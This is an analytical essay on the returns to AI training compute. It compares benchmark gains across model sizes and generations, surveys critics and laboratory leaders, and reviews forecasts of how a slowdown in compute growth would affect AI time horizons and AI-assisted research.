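Better methods also help developers whose budgets never grow. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training, with a leading one that starts at the same budget and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Hardware improves 1.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold a year for both. With A and α for the constants of the scaling law and C₀ for the starting compute, the gap in loss after t years is

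A × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α).

The first factor is 1.4 × 2.8, and the second also includes growth in spending. The table shows the results for their exponent of 0.155 and a starting compute of 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Years | Leader's advantage in compute | Reducible loss, meek | Reducible loss, leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
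| 5 | 580 times | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's compute advantage keeps growing. It shrinks because both developers are approaching the same loss floor and the leader has less left to gain. With Kaplan's smaller exponent, the gap peaks after about ten years.

On these assumptions, a developer with a fixed budget gets ten times the effective compute about every 20 months. Buying ten times more compute today would therefore give a developer a temporary lead of about 20 months over one that waits, which can be worth a great deal commercially.

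The model assumes that better methods help everyone equally. Gundlach's later work on scale-dependent gains suggests that small developers have benefited much less. In an extreme case, where the meek developer's methods improve only 20-fold in 11 years (the gain estimated at 10¹⁶ FLOP), the gap peaks at 0.42 instead of 0.20 and is still 0.32 after ten years. Companies that keep their methods secret would also stay ahead for longer.

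Evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that the gap in benchmark scores between the best available model and the best one at a low price per token had narrowed quickly. When they instead used parameter counts as a rough measure of training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

A follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that the conclusion depends on the measure of performance. If the measure has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, both developers eventually approach the same value and the gap closes. If it has no maximum, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), which itself grows extremely slowly.

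A model's time horizon, the length of task it can finish, has no maximum. If time horizon is inversely proportional to error rate, and errors fall in proportion to reducible loss, the leader in the table can do tasks twice as long as the meek developer's model can after 3.3 years and seven times as long after ten. But both models eventually succeed almost every time on tasks of any fixed length, so a programmer who checks the work every hour would gradually stop noticing the difference. Programmers who want to delegate the longest possible project would keep paying for the larger model.

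Small differences can also stay valuable when developers compete directly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of automated trading, where a tiny speed advantage lets one firm profit before the others. A slightly better model could keep winning such contests long after its lead on ordinary tests had disappeared.

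## What large compute increases have delivered, and what forecasters expect

Developers usually combine better methods and bigger training runs in the same model, so a new model's scores rarely show how much each contributed. The two effects are easier to separate in a few cases where developers have trained models of several sizes with the same methods or multiplied their compute within a few months.

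### What bigger runs added

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, using models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each one is. The scale is arbitrary, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. Epoch AI sets it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only the differences between scores are informative.

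GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before it, but the index's frontier models start with GPT-4, so it cannot measure those jumps. The table shows six later comparisons, using Epoch AI's scores from September 2026. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in compute.

| Comparison | Increase in compute | Index | Gain per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
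| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 10 times | 98.4 to 113.6 | 15 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 to 32 billion | 11 times | 107.2 to 119.2 | 12 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 9 times | 115.4 to 125.5 | 11 points |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | 6 times | 125.5 to 129.0 | 4.5 points |
| Grok 2 to Grok 3 | 15 times | 130.8 to 139.1 | 7 points |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | About 10 times | 126.2 to 137.6 | 11 points |

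In each of the first four rows, the developer used nearly the same text and methods for both models, so they differ almost only in compute. The gains shrink towards the top of the range, though the smallest, between the two largest Llama 3.1 models, is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for those two models overlap, so the true gain could be near zero or more than twice the estimate.

Meta also trained all three Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, an inefficiently large amount for the one with 8 billion parameters. A larger model trained on fewer tokens could have reached the same loss with much less compute. Adjusting for this with the corrected Chinchilla constants lowers the two Llama 3.1 gains to about 7 and 4 points per tenfold increase in compute.

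Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and 3.0 × 10²⁵ for Grok 2, and considers both figures relatively precise. The gain of 7 points per tenfold increase in compute also includes the effect of whatever xAI learned about training between the two models.

The training compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released the same month, is harder to determine. Epoch AI's list gives it 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only three times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵. But Epoch AI inferred that figure from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute. An estimate based on performance also can't be used to measure how much the added compute improved performance. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian,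 who described the goal as another tenfold jump. This would put GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No single cluster was large enough, so OpenAI trained the model across several.

A 10-fold increase in compute thus came with a gain of 11 points, but two years of better methods also contributed. tmychow tried to separate the two effects in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. It used Meta's Llama 3 models, which came out within eight months of one another, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above this trend, which is good evidence that pre-training still helped at this scale. It is weaker evidence that the return had held up, because the trend left out two years of new methods that should have put GPT-4.5 above it.

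Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI was nevertheless disappointed. He believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a common nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though GPT-4.5 scored 3 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 also cost users 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token, as Lockwood calculates. A model can therefore improve roughly as expected on average and still fail commercially if a cheaper model is better at the work customers pay for.

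### A better model from a smaller run

If OpenAI had kept multiplying compute as it had for earlier generations, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer. Instead, it probably used less than GPT-4.5, but still scored 12 points higher on the index, at 150.

*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for all later training. New ways of training models to reason then made tripling the much smaller amount of later training at least as useful as tripling pre-training. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could use the new techniques to get the same overall performance from $20 million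 and $2 million.

This saving does not explain why OpenAI didn't apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5, or train a smaller model for long enough to use as much compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Each experiment takes longer on a large model, and people have to design suitable tasks for RL. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

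"Less compute" refers only to the final training run. That run may have depended on many more experiments, whose compute isn't counted in the comparison. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same pre-trained model, less than a month later. V3 scored 133.1 on the index and R1 139.7. RL for the closely related R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute as pre-training. A few per cent more training compute therefore came with almost the same gain as the tenfold increase between Grok 2 and Grok 3. R1 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so part of the gain comes from extra inference compute.

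Similarly, Grok 4 scored 8 points more than Grok 3, although its estimated compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is only about 9% higher. xAI indicated at the launch that both models had used the same amount of pre-training compute. Epoch AI warns that its estimate for Grok 4 relies on vague public statements, so the real increase could be considerably larger.

These cases suggest that the size of the final training run explains only a small part of the progress from 2023 to 2025. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The index rose 21 points from GPT-4 to o3. At 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, tripling compute would account for only about 5 of those points.

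Epoch AI did not expect this to last. It cited an estimate that developers could expand RL training tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL would soon take up much of the total budget, and tripling RL spending would nearly triple the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that growth in training compute would return to its earlier trend, and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It added that a shortage of good text or RL tasks could prevent this.

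Nobody outside OpenAI can check that prediction. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it credited years of research and large-scale work on pre-training, RL and alignment, but gave no compute figure. No public estimate of training compute seems to exist for any closed frontier model from 2026, and Grok 4 remains the largest known run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers, but those totals are a poor guide to the size of a single run. Experiments, for example, took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to media reports that Epoch AI cites.

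### Progress since 2024

Overall progress has sped up since developers began to train models to reason. Epoch AI first estimated that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. In a newer analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models not trained to reason, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by 14 points a year among reasoning models since September 2024. If the trend for reasoning models continues, the best model at the start of 2027 will score about 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176.

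Growth in training compute did not speed up at the same time. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold yearly growth covers the whole period since 2020, and most of the best models of 2024 and early 2025 used far less compute than the largest models. Larger training runs are therefore unlikely to have caused the acceleration. RL, longer reasoning and better data are more plausible causes.

A much larger gain came on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same minimal software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

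A score on this test depends partly on the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model can remember. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that both scores come from the same model weights. The extra 37 points took no training compute, so 62.7% is the fair score to compare with March.

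With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% at a cost of $49,791 with no extra reasoning, and 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 with the most reasoning. More reasoning per move seems to have saved money overall, perhaps because the model needed fewer moves. But the score did not rise steadily. It fell to 17.5% with a little reasoning, so a test of only the two lowest settings would have suggested that inference compute made the model worse.

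ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim that the model is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world tasks. No one outside OpenAI can say how much of the rise from 0.5% came from compute, because the two models came from different companies and differed in their data, RL, pre-training and probably size.

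In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published more direct evidence about pre-training, a graph of how the company's pre-training loss had fallen over time. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. Pachocki expresses the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Ten times the compute would lower Chinchilla's perplexity from 6.9 to 6.5, according to its published formula.

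This graph contradicts the idea that pre-training has stopped improving. It does not show how much larger runs contributed, because loss over time reflects the combined effects of compute, data and methods. Outsiders also cannot compare it directly with other companies' losses, because the text and tokens differ. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI called on other companies to publish similar figures. Those figures would be more useful plotted against training compute than against time.

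### Forecasts that were wrong

Forecasters who expected poor returns have often underestimated progress. CSET's projection that even a trillion-dollar model would write only 90% of programs correctly was out of date by the time it appeared. CSET concluded that ingenuity can do more than a large investment. Its curve might still fairly describe the returns to spending on the original method, but it was a poor forecast of the best result anyone would achieve, because developers could switch to better methods.

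ARC Prize made a similar mistake without using a scaling curve. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many moves they needed. It expected models to keep needing far more moves than people, even in games the models could win. Within six months, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, although this was with the harness that uses OpenAI's own features.

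Expectations of large gains from scale have also proved wrong. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably meant to be GPT-5 but did not improve enough to be given that name. Greenblatt had thought eight-hour time horizons possible by August 2025, but GPT-5, the leading model that month, reached just over two hours on METR's original suite. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was among the largest models of its time but did not clearly outperform competitors' best models.

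These forecasts failed for different reasons. CSET's figures and ARC Prize's expectation were too low mainly because methods changed in ways they did not account for. The optimists were right that compute and methods would advance, but they overestimated how quickly the results would be useful. A curve that accurately describes the effect of ten times more compute can therefore still lead to a forecast for the next model that is too low or too high.

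### Where public figures disagree

In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI field, calls the largest models from Meta and xAI two of the most expensive failed experiments in history. Meta's latest model had disappointed Mark Zuckerberg, and Elon Musk had said that xAI had to be rebuilt from its foundations. Marcus has argued since 2020 that researchers should instead combine neural networks with explicit models of the world and symbolic reasoning.

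Marcus's examples show that spending heavily doesn't guarantee the best model, but they are weak evidence about whether compute helps. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Muse Spark and xAI's Grok 4.20 both scored about 152 in early 2026. They were slightly ahead of GPT-5 and 6 points behind the leader, a gap of about five months at the recent rate of progress. The companies in front were also spending heavily. To show that xAI's compute was wasted, Marcus would have to compare its models with smaller ones trained in the same way. The jump from Grok 2 to Grok 3 suggests that the larger run helped.

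Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI. He thinks a system that predicts words cannot learn from seeing and acting as people do. He favours systems that discard most of the detail in what they observe and predict only the important features, so that they can plan by simulating the results of their actions. One such system, Meta's V-JEPA 2, enabled a robot to move objects it had never seen.

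LeCun's position is about the limit of the approach, so steady benchmark gains do not refute it. The best evidence for it is how much experience current systems need. Transformer's author passed a driving test after about 50 hours of practice, whereas Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager has already spent years learning to see and move, and a driving system is not a language model. Also, no alternative has yet matched language models across a wide range of tasks.

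Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, now divides the field's history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a return to research "just with big computers". According to Transformer, he argues that developers could easily improve a model by using a hundred times more compute when they were using little, but that new ideas matter more now that they already use so much. This agrees with the diminishing returns in scaling laws.

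The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected on more statistical grounds in 2024. They argued that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, and that no law guarantees new abilities will keep appearing as prediction improves. They also expected developers to run short of text and customers to prefer smaller, cheaper models. Their first point is well supported, because loss is a poor predictor of scores on individual tasks. GPT-5 fits their expectation about size, but developers have since found gains from RL that do not depend on more text.

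Laboratory leaders often accept that returns diminish but dispute that this makes scaling a bad investment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which would mean that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. He argued that the economic value of intelligence rises much faster than intelligence itself, so exponentially growing investment still makes sense.

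OpenAI later supported this argument with two graphs showing that its compute and revenue each roughly tripled every year. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord doubts that the growth in compute caused the growth in revenue. That would require revenue to be almost exactly proportional to compute, and to have stayed so when developers moved from pre-training to RL and longer reasoning. He thinks it more likely that rising revenue let OpenAI buy more compute. He also doubts that OpenAI would have earned ten times as much in a given year if it had somehow obtained ten times the compute.

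Ord's objection is persuasive, but it defeats only the claim of proportional returns. Revenue could rise much less than tenfold and still repay the cost of the larger model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic maintains that pre-training still yields gains and that RL improves with scale in a similar way. Leaders like Amodei and Altman have seen private results that critics have not, but they need investors to believe that more compute will pay off. Pachocki's graph makes part of their case easier to judge, though it also comes from an AI company with a stake in the answer.

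### Ord's expected slowdown

In February 2026, Ord predicted that AI progress would slow appreciably in 2027 or later, and perhaps a little in 2026. He thinks scaling has boosted progress since 2020 and that this boost will halve. When a commenter asked whether he meant repeated halving, Ord replied that he meant scaling would become less important in general, and that he was not predicting progress at half speed. Scaling would still help, but it would no longer be the main influence on the pace of progress.

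He bases this on how much further developers can scale. RL could expand about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training. Developers could then expand it tenfold again, because GPT-4.5's training had already reached that scale. Further increases would multiply the entire budget. Developers may not find enough good text to expand pre-training, and longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive.

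Ord allows that developers may keep finding new uses for compute as old ones run out, just as chipmakers kept finding ways to sustain Moore's law. He also thinks benchmarks now overstate the models' abilities more than they used to. RL works best where a program can check the answer and where companies care enough to train for the task, so progress on other kinds of work may already be slower than progress on benchmarks.

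Fast progress during 2026 is compatible with his forecast, since he expected most of the slowdown to come later. The forecast will get a clearer test if growth in training compute slows. If the best score on the Capabilities Index still rises by about 14 points a year after that, either better methods have replaced compute as the main source of progress or he overestimated the importance of compute.

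### Time horizons if compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn the same concern into a formula. They start from two trends for OpenAI between about 2019 and 2025, in which both its models' time horizons and its compute for research and training grew exponentially. Their argument has three steps:

1. A model's time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A.
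2. Researchers improve A by running experiments, so its growth depends on the compute available for experiments. New ideas also get harder to find as A rises. After a short adjustment, A grows at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute.
3. If experiments and training each take a constant share of total compute, A and C both slow down when total compute does. Because both trends were exponential, the time horizon must follow a power law in effective compute.

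In symbols,

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute,

where γ is the exponent of the power law, λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The constants stay the same, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

These growth rates are on a logarithmic scale, so if compute has been growing fivefold a year, halving that rate means growing by √5, or about 2.2 times, a year. A time horizon that used to double every 7 months would then double every 14 months. Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours would take four years instead of two.

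Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% success, they would reach it seven years later than under the old trend. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to come after compute growth slows.

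The researchers tested the power law on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Within each family, time horizon rose with training compute along a roughly straight line on a log-log plot. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they adjusted for models with an inefficient balance of parameters and text. The curve flattened somewhat at the top. They also had to infer most of the horizons from other benchmarks, so they describe the evidence as consistent with their model but not decisive.

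More recent results cast doubt on the forecast. GPT-5 had a horizon of 3.6 hours in August 2025 on METR's enlarged suite. If the best horizon had doubled every seven months from there, it would have reached about 8 hours by the spring of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. METR later concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in compute, mainly because researchers were using AI in their work. Whitfill and colleagues' formula allows such a speedup only if compute for experiments grows faster.

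### Whether AI-assisted research could make up for it

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the methods for building AI, the resulting systems improve those methods faster, and progress accelerates without more hardware. They leave researchers' labour out of their main forecast because they assume that experiments are the bottleneck. If labour matters too, millions of AI researchers could keep algorithmic progress going after compute growth slows.

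The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of advanced AI, takes this possibility seriously and thinks AI-assisted research could offset a slowdown in compute. In December 2026, Larsen and two co-authors from the project argued that slowing fundamental advances was urgent. They judged that Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity would help, but less than other measures. One objection was that a developer could satisfy such a limit and still build a very capable model.

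If many methods save more compute in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, automated research may achieve less than past progress suggests. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient but a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient. Attributing the whole gain to research would exaggerate what AI researchers could do with a fixed number of chips.

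Davidson thinks the exaggeration is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. Compute does not grow much in that time, so most of the measured gain would come from new methods. He is guessing how often companies measure, and he asks them to publish the data that would confirm it. Even if he is right, AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments. A company that already used 90% of its compute for experiments could increase that share by at most a ninth. To run more experiments after that, it would need new hardware or experiments that use less compute.
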